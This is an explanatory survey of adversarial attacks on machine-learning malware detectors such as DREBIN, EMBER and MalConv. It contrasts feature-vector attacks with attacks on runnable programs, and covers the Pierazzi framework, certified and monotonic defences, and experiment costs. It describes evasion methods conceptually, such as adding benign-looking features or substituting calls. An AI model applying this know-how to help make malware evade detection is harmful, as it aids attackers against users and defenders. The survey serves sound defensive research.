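# Adversarial malware examples as feature vectors and as runnable programs: what each kind of evaluation shows

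## How a malware detector turns a program into numbers, and the two ways to test it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking a disk for ransom or running up charges on a phone. A malware detector is a program that examines a file and labels it malicious or benign. The oldest kind compares the file with a database of signatures, which are patterns from malware that analysts have already confirmed, so it catches only known malware. This is a serious limit given how much malware there is. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from the antivirus firm Kaspersky of about 360,000 malware detections a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them Windows programs. To detect new malware, developers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled files, and it can then score files that no analyst has seen.

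An attacker can get a malicious program past a learned detector by altering it until the verdict changes. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how easily this works, and they call the altered sample an adversarial example. Some researchers change only the list of numbers that the detector computes from a program. Others change the program itself and let the detector compute the numbers again. Both groups report that malware "evaded" a detector, but they mean different things by it.

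### From program to vector

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) defines static detection as classifying a file without executing it, and dynamic detection as classifying it by what it does at run time, such as the sequence of system calls it makes. Dynamic detection requires a specially instrumented environment and a good deal of computing power, as *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) explains. Some malware can also recognise that environment and change its behaviour there. Static detection needs less computing power and works before the program runs, but it can miss code that is obfuscated or that the program loads only at run time. The three designs described below are all static.

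Whichever source a detector draws on, its classifier works on numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard notation. The problem space Z is the set of real objects, such as Android apps, Windows executables or PDF files. The feature space X is the set of numerical vectors the classifier takes as input. The feature mapping φ converts an object z to its vector x, so φ(z) = x.

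DREBIN, an Android detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented in *Drebin*, has the simplest φ of the three. It collects eight sets of text strings from an app. Four sets come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares the hardware, permissions and components it needs and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the disassembled code: calls to restricted functions, permissions the app both requests and uses, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses. In the authors' data these sets held roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string has one position in the vector, with a 1 if the app contains it and a 0 if not. An app that sends premium-rate text messages has a 1 at the permission SEND_SMS and another at the entry for telephony hardware. A linear model gives every string s a learned weight w_s, and the app's score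 is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

f(x) = Σ w_s, over all strings s present in the app

If the score exceeds a threshold t, DREBIN labels the app malicious. φ records whether a call occurs somewhere in the code, but not how often it occurs, in what order, or whether it ever executes. Many different apps can therefore share one vector.

Anderson and Roth's EMBER, for Windows executables, is both a dataset of 1.1 million files and a method for turning each file into features. Five of its eight feature groups require parsing the file: general properties (such as size), header fields, imported functions, exported functions and sections. The other three ignore the file format: a count of each of the 256 byte values, a histogram that pairs byte values with how random the surrounding bytes look, and summary statistics on readable text. Lists of function names vary in length,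 so the code hashes them into a fixed number of bins (1,024 for imported functions), and two unrelated names can land in the same bin. The result is 2,351 numbers per file, which an ensemble of decision trees turns into a score.

EMBER is old by the standards of the field, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark and feature definition. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 3.2 million files in six formats, with 2,568 numbers per vector. The EMBER releases contain vectors and file identifiers but not the original files, in part because copyright protects many benign programs. This is one practical reason some experiments work only with vectors.

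Raff and colleagues designed the third detector, MalConv, to work without hand-built features. It is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows executable. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), it accepts up to 2 megabytes, pads shorter files and cuts longer ones. It then converts each byte into eight learned numbers, as *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes, because nearby byte values don't imply similar meanings. Byte 65, for example, is no closer in meaning to byte 66 than to byte 200. A layer of 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide, passes over the sequence, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurred. The output is the probability that the file is malware. When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files used to build EMBER, it performed slightly worse than their decision trees. Work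 on raw bytes has continued, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) follows it from MalConv to recent detectors that use Transformers, the architecture used in large language models.

MalConv's input is practically the file itself, which makes the difference between vector and program smaller. A difference remains because most strings of bytes are not working programs. Also, apart from padding, only 256 points in the eight-number space stand for an actual byte, so a numerical optimiser that moves freely in that space will usually stop somewhere between them.

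### Thresholds, evasion and what the attacker knows

All three detectors compare a score with a detection threshold, which the operator chooses by deciding how many false alarms to accept. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.871, EMBER's original model flags fewer than 0.1% of benign files and detects about 93% of the malware in its test set. At a 1% false positive rate, it detects more than 98%. DREBIN detected 94% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, which its paper describes as one false alarm per hundred installed apps. That is a lot for a product on millions of phones, and Joyce and colleagues point out that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

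An evasion attack changes a malicious sample after the detector has been trained, so that the sample's score falls to the benign side of the threshold. The threshold affects every evasion result. A strict limit on false alarms raises it, so the attacker does not have to lower the score as much. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, add that an attacker gains little by barely crossing the threshold, because the defender can move it slightly and catch the sample. Their attacker therefore seeks the lowest score possible within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the study allows.

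Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Under Pierazzi and colleagues' definitions, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, typically the features, and trains a substitute model on other data. A black-box attacker has no inside information about the model but has a rough idea of what kind of features the detector extracts. Knowing less doesn't always weaken an attack much. In Biggio and colleagues' experiments on PDF malware, an attacker whose substitute model had learned from only 100 samples did nearly as well as one with full knowledge. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) divided this knowledge into features, training data and classifier, which gives eight combinations. They tested only the four in which the attacker knows the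 features well, because they knew of no technique for the rest.

How much the attacker knows about the detector doesn't determine whether the attack changes a program. Both white-box and black-box attacks can produce a working app or only edit feature vectors.

### Pixels and programs

Research on adversarial examples developed largely around images, where editing the vector is almost the same as editing the object. Biggio and colleagues started with a picture of a handwritten 3, stored as 784 grey values, and adjusted the values until a classifier labeled it a 7. The adjusted values can be displayed as pixels, giving a picture that anyone can look at.

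Changing the text-message app's SEND_SMS entry from 1 to 0 may well lower its DREBIN score, but an app without that permission normally cannot send text messages, so the new vector describes an app that has lost its malicious function. Other edits produce a vector that no app could have. DREBIN counts a permission as used only if the app also requests it, so φ cannot produce a vector with a 1 for using SEND_SMS and a 0 for requesting it.

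Šrndić and Laskov encountered this problem when they optimised the vector of a malicious PDF and then tried to build a file to match. The optimised vector had a file size of −426,760 bytes, a format version of −4, and an author name of length zero that contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The file they built was 26,782 bytes long, with version 0 and an eleven-character author name. It was close enough to the optimised vector to be useful for evasion, but did not match it.

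The feature map φ turns programs into vectors, but in general it can't be inverted to turn a vector back into a program. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. A vector is realisable if some working program with the original malicious behaviour would produce it. For Windows malware, Ling and colleagues divide this requirement into keeping the file format valid, the program executable and its behaviour malicious, none of which is guaranteed when a vector is edited directly.

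Restricting how a feature vector can be edited can help keep it within what a real file could produce. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues represented each file by counts of certain keywords. They let the counts rise but never fall, because adding objects to a PDF is easy and removing them tends to break it. Even under that rule, a linear classifier nearly always failed after five to ten additions. They argued that a file matching the altered counts would be straightforward to make, but said that some other feature mappings are not as easy to reverse.

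### One sample through both evaluations

Suppose a DREBIN-style detector correctly flags the text-message app, and two research teams want to know whether the app could evade it. One team runs a feature-space attack, and the other runs a problem-space attack.

| Step | Feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The app's vector x, often straight from a dataset | The app itself, z |
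| Choose a change | A change δ to the vector, within the rules and the budget | A change to the app, of a kind the study permits, such as adding content |
| Build a new app | Omitted | Performed, giving z′ |
| Check that it runs and still does harm | Omitted; the rules on δ stand in for the check | Performed, more or less thoroughly |
| Extract features again | Omitted; x + δ goes straight to the classifier | Performed, giving φ(z′) |
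| Compare the score with the threshold | Performed | Performed |

The omissions in the middle column are deliberate. *A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes feature-space attacks as models of evasion that use a mathematical cost for changing features instead of checking whether the malware still works. Such models are quick to run and easy to repeat. According to the paper, problem-space attacks take careful engineering for each file format and are hard to reproduce at scale.

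The right-hand column also leaves things out. The second team tries only the changes its tools can make, so a failure to evade the detector doesn't rule out an evasive version of the app. The re-extracted features also reflect the change's other effects on the app, including unwanted ones. The detector in the experiment is usually a single classifier on a laboratory machine.

### Where the two terms came from

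The distinction developed in work on PDF malware. The designers of PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files, had tested its robustness by altering its six most important features directly in the vectors. Šrndić and Laskov objected that the features depend on one another, so real files with those vectors might not exist. They modified 100 malicious PDFs and submitted them to the live service, an attack they described as "entirely in problem space". PDFrate's scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33% when the attackers knew only part of the feature set, and to about 28% when they knew more. Two years later, in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans altered malicious PDFs at random and searched for variants that kept their malicious behaviour but were classified as benign. They found such variants for all 500 starting files, against both PDFrate and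 a second classifier, Hidost.

Tong and colleagues then compared the two terms and asked whether attacks on vectors are useful substitutes for real attacks. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) observed that most optimisation-based attacks on PDF detectors had never produced a PDF. Pierazzi and colleagues supplied formal definitions that cover images, text and software, and extended the argument to Android by targeting DREBIN. By their count, only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the previous six years dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space. By the time of *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending Android detectors, the gap between the two spaces was standard background knowledge.

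*PAD* reports preliminary experiments in which unwanted side effects did little to weaken attacks on a refined version of DREBIN's features. If that held generally, experiments on feature vectors could adequately replace tests on runnable programs, and would be easier to run. If it does not, vector experiments may exaggerate the danger by counting vectors that no program can have, or understate it by forbidding changes that would leave a real program working.

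A result about runnable programs may not tell us about attacks in the real world. An altered file that gets past one classifier in a laboratory may still face other defences, and attackers will only use this method if they find it worth the effort, since there are other ways to avoid detection. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first, and a file can end up in that collection without anyone having attacked a classifier.

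## What theory proves about the link between vectors and programs

Experiments on vectors are easy to run, so it would help to know what their results imply about programs. Pierazzi and colleagues addressed this formally by writing both kinds of attack as optimisation problems and proving two theorems about how the solutions relate. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, added a study of defences and renamed one part of the framework. The theorems rest on assumptions that some ordinary experimental choices break.

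### The same search in two spaces

Let f(x) be the detector's malicious score for a vector x minus its benign score, so that a negative f means the detector labels x benign. For a detector like DREBIN, f is simply the score minus the threshold. A feature-space attack starts from the vector x of a malicious program and looks for the change δ that pushes f as low as possible:

minimise f(x + δ), over all changes δ that satisfy Ω

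Ω stands for the feature-space constraints, which define the allowed changes to the vector. For images, Ω usually limits the size of the change so that the picture still looks the same. For software, it usually fixes which features may change and in which direction. A common rule lets the attacker add API calls (requests to functions of the operating system) but not remove them. The attack succeeds if f ends up below zero. For a safety margin, a researcher can require f to fall below −κ, where κ is the desired attack confidence.

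A problem-space attack searches over programs. Let T be a sequence of transformations, each of which adds, removes or modifies something, and let T(z) be the program that results from applying them to z:

minimise f(φ(T(z))), over all sequences T for which T(z) satisfies Γ

Γ stands for the problem-space constraints, the rules that the changed program must obey.

Because of the inverse feature-mapping problem, an attacker usually can't find a suitable vector and convert it into a program. If φ is differentiable, as in a neural network that reads pixels, the attacker can use the gradient to change the input itself without an inverse. But a software feature such as "contains this string" jumps from 0 to 1, so there is usually no gradient to follow back to the program, and the attacker has to try changes and observe their effects. Some searches start with random mutations and learn which ones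 help. Others compute a promising direction for the vector and look for program changes that roughly follow it. An attack can combine both methods.

### What a valid program must satisfy

Γ has four parts, three of which are available transformations, preserved semantics and plausibility. The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, for example adding code but not removing it. Preserved semantics means that the changed program still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the framework defines it as passing an agreed suite of tests, which can miss changes in behaviour. Plausibility means that a person who inspects the program finds nothing odd about it. Establishing this usually takes human judgement.

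The fourth part is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean a file before classifying it, for example by deleting code that never runs, so the attack shouldn't depend on anything the cleaning removes. Cortellazzi and colleagues call this constraint "absent artifacts". The original formal version requires every expected cleaning step to leave the modified program exactly as it was. This is stricter than the idea requires, because a cleaning step could alter an irrelevant part of the file and leave the evasion intact.

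This constraint rules out some attacks that otherwise look convincing. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues, which added features only to the manifest. The additions don't disrupt the app's behaviour, but a defender can detect and discard permissions that no code uses.

Rules about programs (Γ) imply rules about vectors (Ω). For instance, if an attacker can only add code, a feature that records the presence of an API call cannot go from 1 to 0. Some program rules have no counterpart in Ω. An attacker may want the app to stay about as large as a typical benign app, but Ω cannot express this if the vector doesn't record size. So when researchers derive Ω from Γ, Γ is at least as strict as Ω and usually stricter.

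### Side effects

Suppose an attacker wants to add one API call because the detector associates it with benign apps. A working call needs valid parameters, and the app may have to import other code before it can make the call. Names in the new code may clash with existing names and need changing. Each of these adjustments can alter further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes side-effect features, η, and write the vector of the finished program as

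φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where δ* is the change that the vector attack recommended. In this equation η is whatever separates the recommended vector from the real one, so it also absorbs any recommended change that the attacker could not make.

Side effects come from the requirements of working software, not from following the gradient, and may raise or lower the malicious score. They also depend on the program, so adding the same code to two apps can produce different side effects. The framework therefore treats them as generally infeasible to compute in advance.

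### A worked example

A linear detector flags a program when its score is positive, and a malicious sample scores 2.5. The sample lacks three features that would lower its score: A by 1.5, B by 1.2 and D by 0.9. A vector attack adds A and B and reaches 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.2, which counts as an evasion.

In real programs, any code that contains feature B also contains feature C, which adds 0.8 to the score. The actual program therefore scores 0.6, and the detector catches it. If the attacker also adds D, the score drops to −0.3 and the program evades detection, with four feature changes in total.

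The table shows the lowest score each search can reach under a cap on the number of feature changes. The vector search treats the features as independent, while in the program search, adding B also adds C.

| Largest number of changes | Lowest score, vectors | Lowest score, real programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (A) | 1.0 (A) |
| 2 | −0.2 (A, B) | 0.1 (A, D) |
| 3 | −1.1 (A, B, D) | 0.1 (A, D) |
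| 4 | −1.1 (A, B, D) | −0.3 (A, B, C, D) |

A vector study with a budget of one change would find this detector robust. No program that differs in a single feature evades it, but an attacker has no reason to stop at one feature, and the program with four changes does evade it. With a budget of two or three, the same study would report evasions that no real program within the budget can reproduce. The study would therefore underestimate the danger with a budget of one and exaggerate it with a budget of two or three, on the same detector and sample.

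A rule that adding B always adds C would make the two columns agree. Such rules are difficult to write for thousands of features, partly because the rules vary from program to program. If the sample had already contained C, its score of 2.5 would have included the 0.8, and adding A and B would have been enough.

### When failure on vectors implies safety

In their first theorem, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if an evasive vector exists that satisfies Ω. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some valid program evades the detector but no allowed vector does. Let δ† be the sum of the feature changes caused by the program's transformations. Since the rules on programs determine the rules on vectors, δ† must satisfy Ω. But then x + δ† is an allowed vector that evades the detector, which contradicts the assumption.

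The proof depends on δ† satisfying Ω, so Ω has to admit the vector of every valid program. A limit on the number of changes can break this condition. In the example, a limit of one excludes the program with four changes, so the theorem doesn't apply and the failed vector attack implies nothing about that program. Pierazzi and colleagues give a size limit as an example of Ω for images, where it keeps the altered picture close to the original. They consider such limits less relevant to attacks on programs.

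The theorem concerns whether an evasive vector exists, not whether a particular search finds one. For a linear model and features that an attacker can only add, the best vector is easy to compute. The researcher adds every allowed feature with a negative weight, and if the score is still positive, no evasive vector exists. But a neural network's score can have many local minima, and a search that follows the gradient may stop at one of them even when a much lower score exists elsewhere. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no evasive vector exists, or that no evasive program does.

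Researchers often summarise the relationship more loosely. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), for example, describes a feature-space attack as only a theoretical upper bound. That is correct if Ω is wide enough and the search is exhaustive. A vector attack with a small budget, or one that stops early, gives no upper bound on what an attacker can do with programs.

### When success on vectors implies a working attack

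The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An evasive program must exist if an evasive vector exists and if, for every change that Ω allows, some valid program realises exactly that change with no side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The proof builds the program one feature at a time. If the attacker can change any single feature by any amount without affecting the others, a series of such changes can produce any vector the attack requires.

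This is far more than an attacker needs, since one valid program on the benign side of the threshold is enough, whether or not the optimiser chose its vector. In the worked example, no program has B without C, so the sufficient condition fails, but an evasive program still exists. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that they require every change to be realisable because an attacker may not know the one transformation that would work. Their condition therefore covers only attackers who are sure to succeed, a much smaller group than those who can succeed.

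The proof also equates "every allowed change is realisable" with "every feature can change on its own". These conditions differ when Ω itself links features, as it must for the permissions that DREBIN records as requested and as used.

A more practical corollary applies when the condition holds for only some features. The attacker can then restrict the search to those features and know that every vector found has a corresponding program. Manifest permissions look like good candidates because they are easy to add without changing anything else. But if the defender discards unused permissions, the preprocessing constraint excludes them, leaving the attacker fewer features to change freely.

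What a vector result implies thus depends on how the vectors that Ω allows relate to the vectors that valid programs can have:

| Vectors that Ω allows | If a vector evades | If no allowed vector evades |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors of valid programs, and others too | An evasive program may or may not exist | No evasive program exists |
| Only vectors of valid programs, but not all of them | An evasive program exists | An evasive program may still exist |
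| Exactly the vectors of valid programs | An evasive program exists | No evasive program exists |
| Some vectors of valid programs and some impossible ones | An evasive program may or may not exist | An evasive program may still exist |

A study with a tight budget and incomplete rules about which features go together is in the bottom row. Neither theorem helps there, and only building programs can show whether the study's result holds for real programs. Widening Ω until it is certain to cover every valid program moves the study to the top row. A negative result is informative there but hard to obtain, because the attack can choose from many vectors that no program could produce.

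### Why a maximum-confidence attack can only lose

An attacker can also look for the lowest possible score, which Pierazzi and colleagues call a maximum-confidence attack. When this attack moves from vectors to real programs, its confidence can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. The reason is elementary: the lowest value of f over a large set is never higher than its lowest value over a part of that set. If the vectors of valid programs are a part of what Ω allows, then

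lowest f over allowed vectors ≤ lowest f over valid programs

In the worked example without a budget, the lowest vector score is −1.1 and the lowest program score is −0.3. The attacker loses 0.8 of confidence but still evades detection. An attack that required a confidence of at least 0.5 would succeed on the vector but fail on the program.

The same inequality guarantees neither success nor failure for an attack that stops just past the threshold. The vector with A and B scores −0.2, and the side effect C pushes the score back over the threshold to 0.6. If C had lowered the score by 0.8 instead, the program would have reached −1.0 and evaded by a wider margin than the vector. An attacker who expects side effects therefore has a reason to aim well past the threshold, and minimal evasions reported on vectors are the ones that side effects can most easily undo.

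The inequality requires the same two assumptions as the necessary condition. If a budget excludes low-scoring programs, or if the vector search stops at a local minimum, a real program can score lower than the "maximum-confidence" vector.

### Certificates over a ball of vectors

When an attack fails, a better attack might still succeed. A robustness certificate rules this out within a stated set of changes by proving that none of them can alter the detector's classification of a given sample. To cover real attacks, the set must contain the vectors of the programs that attackers can build.

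Certificates for images usually cover a ball, meaning every vector within some distance R of the original. A standard way to obtain one is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a well-known theorem in 2019. The defender makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every coordinate, and the majority verdict has probability at least p. Then no change shorter than

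R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and has nothing to do with the feature mapping φ. A more lopsided vote gives a larger radius.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Windows programs, using a version of EMBER's features with 2,381 numbers. The method sorts the features into groups of about 50. For each copy, it sets a fifth of the groups to zero and adds noise to a tenth of the remaining features. At test time, it takes a vote over 50 copies. The paper illustrates the certificate with a hypothetical case in which 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious. A cautious statistical estimate then puts the true share at 0.78 or more, which gives a certified radius of about 0.23 when σ = 0.3.

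That ball is tiny in the original units. EMBER includes file size in bytes as a feature, so unless the defender rescales the features, a program one byte longer lies outside the ball. A large change to a malware program may move its vector thousands of units and leave the program fully functional.

The proof also has a problem. The formula for R assumes noise on every coordinate, but in the set-up that Giri and colleagues describe, any given feature reaches the classifier unaltered in about 72% of the copies. Their classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, and a tree can split on a value right next to the sample's. An arbitrarily small change to that feature could then flip up to 72% of the votes and so change the verdict. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the stated radius isn't a guarantee for this kind of noise.

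Their tests on actual files give little support either. They ran malware through an automatic tool that rewrites a program's code, then extracted the features again. The undefended detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The detectors differed widely only when the researchers also added synthetic noise to the vectors. At the highest noise level, the undefended detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. This is evidence of robustness to noisy vectors, but it is unclear whether any program would produce such vectors.

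Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a ball, which limits the size of a change, is the wrong kind of set for malware. Changes to an image must be small so that a person looking at it doesn't notice them. Nobody looks at a malicious program's bytes before it runs, so the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program keeps working.

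One response is to measure distance between programs instead of between vectors. Giri and colleagues list earlier certificates for detectors that read raw bytes, and some of these certificates cover any change confined to one stretch of the file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines a distance on the tree of objects that makes up a PDF file and trains classifiers with guarantees for small distances. Such a guarantee applies to edits that an attacker can make, but only up to a fixed limit, so it does not cover an attacker who makes more edits.

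### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Another response is to drop the budget and restrict the direction of change. A detector is monotonic if its malicious score never falls when a feature increases, so an attacker cannot lower the score by adding benign-looking material. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed this defence in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to execution logs, so extra lines in a log cannot make a program look less suspicious.

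In the worked example, a monotonic detector could not give A, B and D negative weights. If it ignored them, adding them would leave the sample's score at 2.5, and adding C would raise it to 3.3. The drawback is more false alarms, because the negative weights presumably help the original detector recognize benign apps. A benign app with A, B and D and suspicious features worth 2.5 would score −1.1 on the original detector but 2.5 on the monotonic one, which is a false alarm. Incer and colleagues trained a monotonic classifier on more than a million Windows executables and detected 62% of later malware at a 1% false positive rate. This detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features.

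Gimenez and colleagues show when monotonicity protects a detector against changes to programs. They write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ through any number of the available transformations. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every such P′. They prove that a detector is robust if its feature mapping is monotonic, meaning that the attacker's transformations never lower any feature, and the classifier on top of it is also monotonic.

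A monotonic classifier can still be evaded if an attacker can lower its features. EMBER's byte histogram records proportions, so adding text full of other characters lowers a given byte's share without removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had correctly flagged. With EMBER features, boosted decision trees with a monotonic constraint resisted all eight attacks on 73.5% of the files, slightly less than the 75.0% for unconstrained trees. With 40 features that the researchers chose because an attacker would find them hard to lower, the monotonic trees resisted all eight attacks on every file, but they were much worse at telling malware from benign software. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%, was 76.2%, compared with 92.7% with EMBER features.

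An unconstrained neural network on the same 40 features had an area under the curve of 89.9% and resisted all eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds. These results make it look like the better detector, but they don't prove that it would resist other attacks or longer ones. The monotonic trees are proven to resist evasion, provided the attacker cannot lower any of the 40 features. The features were chosen on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. An attacker with the source can change things that are hard to alter in the finished file, such as the functions a program imports.

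The paper also proves a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. The proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, though the definition only requires that the verdict never switches from malicious to benign. The argument still works when applied to the verdict instead of the score, but the verdict can then serve as the single processed feature. The result therefore shows that a monotonic form exists, but not how to find useful features.

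### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Herzog and colleagues use an Android detector called MalSets to address the loss of accuracy. It uses DREBIN's strings, but a text encoder turns each string into numbers, so strings that never appeared in training can still affect the score. A small network converts each string's numbers into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value across the app's strings, and a final layer with non-negative weights combines these largest values into a score.

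Taking the maximum at each position prevents added benign strings from cancelling out evidence of malice. Suppose a malicious string produces a 3 at some position and an added benign string produces −2. Summing the values would give 1, but the maximum is still 3. Since an added string can raise a maximum but never lower it, and the final layer cannot turn a rise into a lower score, the whole detector is monotonic under additions.

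They trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table compares four designs with and without the monotonic constraint. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware that the detector classifies as benign after the attack, averaged over the test period. The table gives this rate for the strongest attacker, who knows the model completely.

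| Design | F1, unconstrained | Attack success rate, unconstrained | F1, monotonic | Attack success rate, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Neural network on a fixed list of strings | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets still loses a fifth of its F1 but ends up slightly ahead of the ordinary neural network. Partial monotonicity did not work. When Herzog and colleagues made only the neural network's output layer non-negative, F1 fell to 17.5 and the strongest attacker still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

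Some of a monotonic detector's errors come from its limited feature set. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used all strings.

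The zeros in the table follow from the proof, so the experiment mostly confirms that the implementation is correct. The experiment did not rebuild and run each altered app; the attacks combined the app's strings with previously computed feature changes for pieces of benign code, up to 100 pieces per app. For the guarantee to hold for real apps, the feature extractor must return every string from the original app after the change, along with any new ones. Side effects that only add strings do not break the guarantee. If inserting code forces the attacker to rename something in the original app, a string could disappear, and the proof does not cover that case.

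### Removal and substitution

The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate removal of features. Microsoft, which has described its own monotonic models, notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obfuscate features, but treat both as out of scope. How hard removal is depends on the file format. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* trains for deletions as well as insertions, on the grounds that deletion often takes an attacker little effort.

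Gimenez and colleagues designed a second system, ERDALT, to handle substitution. If an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one, the count for the first call falls and the count for the second rises. A monotonic classifier can therefore rely on the sum of the two counts, which doesn't change, but not on either count alone. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. A linear layer combines the features so that none of the known attack changes lowers its outputs, and a monotonic network classifies the result. On EMBER features, ERDALT resisted all eight attacks on 96.0% of files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its area under the curve was 93.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network.

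Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if training includes every feature change that the attacker's transformations can cause, and if there are finitely many such changes. To justify this, they assume that a given transformation changes the features in the same way in every program. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that side effects can make this false. ERDALT learned from 1,033 adversarial examples, so it will have missed some of the possible changes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe it as empirically robust rather than certified.

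## Experiments that change only feature vectors

A study that changes only feature vectors can't support firm conclusions about programs unless it identifies which vectors real programs can have, and few studies do this. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, observe that most research has used general-purpose attacks that don't account for whether a real program could have the altered vector. Altering real malware takes more time, skill and care than changing its feature vector.

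### What it costs to work with real malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues timed three attacks on detectors of Windows malware.

| Attack | What it changes | How it searches | Average time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The vector, with no rules about file structure | Follows the gradient | 0.002 seconds |
| MoEvA2 | The vector, under rules about file structure | Genetic algorithm | 36 seconds |
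| AIMED | The file itself | Genetic algorithm | 45.3 seconds |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates how each feature affects the score and moves the features a small step in the direction that helps the attacker. If the result exceeds the perturbation budget, PGD pulls it back to the limit before taking the next step. MoEvA2 and AIMED use genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidates, keep the best and repeat. AIMED also runs each altered file to check that it still works. Generating 1,500 examples would take PGD 3 seconds, MoEvA2 15 hours and AIMED 19 hours.

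Handling files accounts for little of this difference in running time, since AIMED takes only about a quarter longer than MoEvA2, which never builds a file. The large gap is between attacks that follow a gradient and attacks that search without one. In the same paper, a gradient attack that satisfied constraints on network traffic took only 0.95 seconds per example against botnet detectors, compared with 0.12 for PGD.

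PGD needs gradients, but the malware detector in this experiment was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, which has no useful gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same data and ran PGD on that network, so PGD's speed came from using a different model as the target.

Researchers can also struggle to get malware files and the software to alter them. The DREBIN dataset supplies ready-made features for its 129,013 apps, so an experiment can begin without opening an app. Ling and colleagues note that security companies usually treat raw Windows malware files as private property and rarely release them. Android researchers can get app files from AndroZoo, a large archive, but they also need software that can alter an app without breaking it. Herzog and colleagues point out that anyone who wants the code for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android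 apps has to contact them.

Live malware can also damage the researcher's own computer, so Dyrmishi and colleagues advise running attacks that use it only inside an isolated virtual machine. The attacks also take different amounts of engineering work. PGD is included in standard software libraries, while MoEvA2 needs an expert to write the rules of the file format as formulas, and a file-changing attack needs its own tested set of program changes.

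Feature vectors also let the researcher set exactly how much an attacker can change. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe an Android malware detection competition they won. In one track, the attacker could change at most k of about 1.46 million yes/no features. Every entrant faced the same limit and had to keep false alarms on benign apps below 1%. Such a limit is difficult to enforce on real apps, where one change to the code can alter several features. The competition tested altered apps in a separate track.

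Some of this work is becoming easier. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports 379,680 evaluations of attacks that change Android apps, the largest such experiment so far. At AIMED's speed, one machine would need more than six months to run that many.

### Changes with no rules about programs

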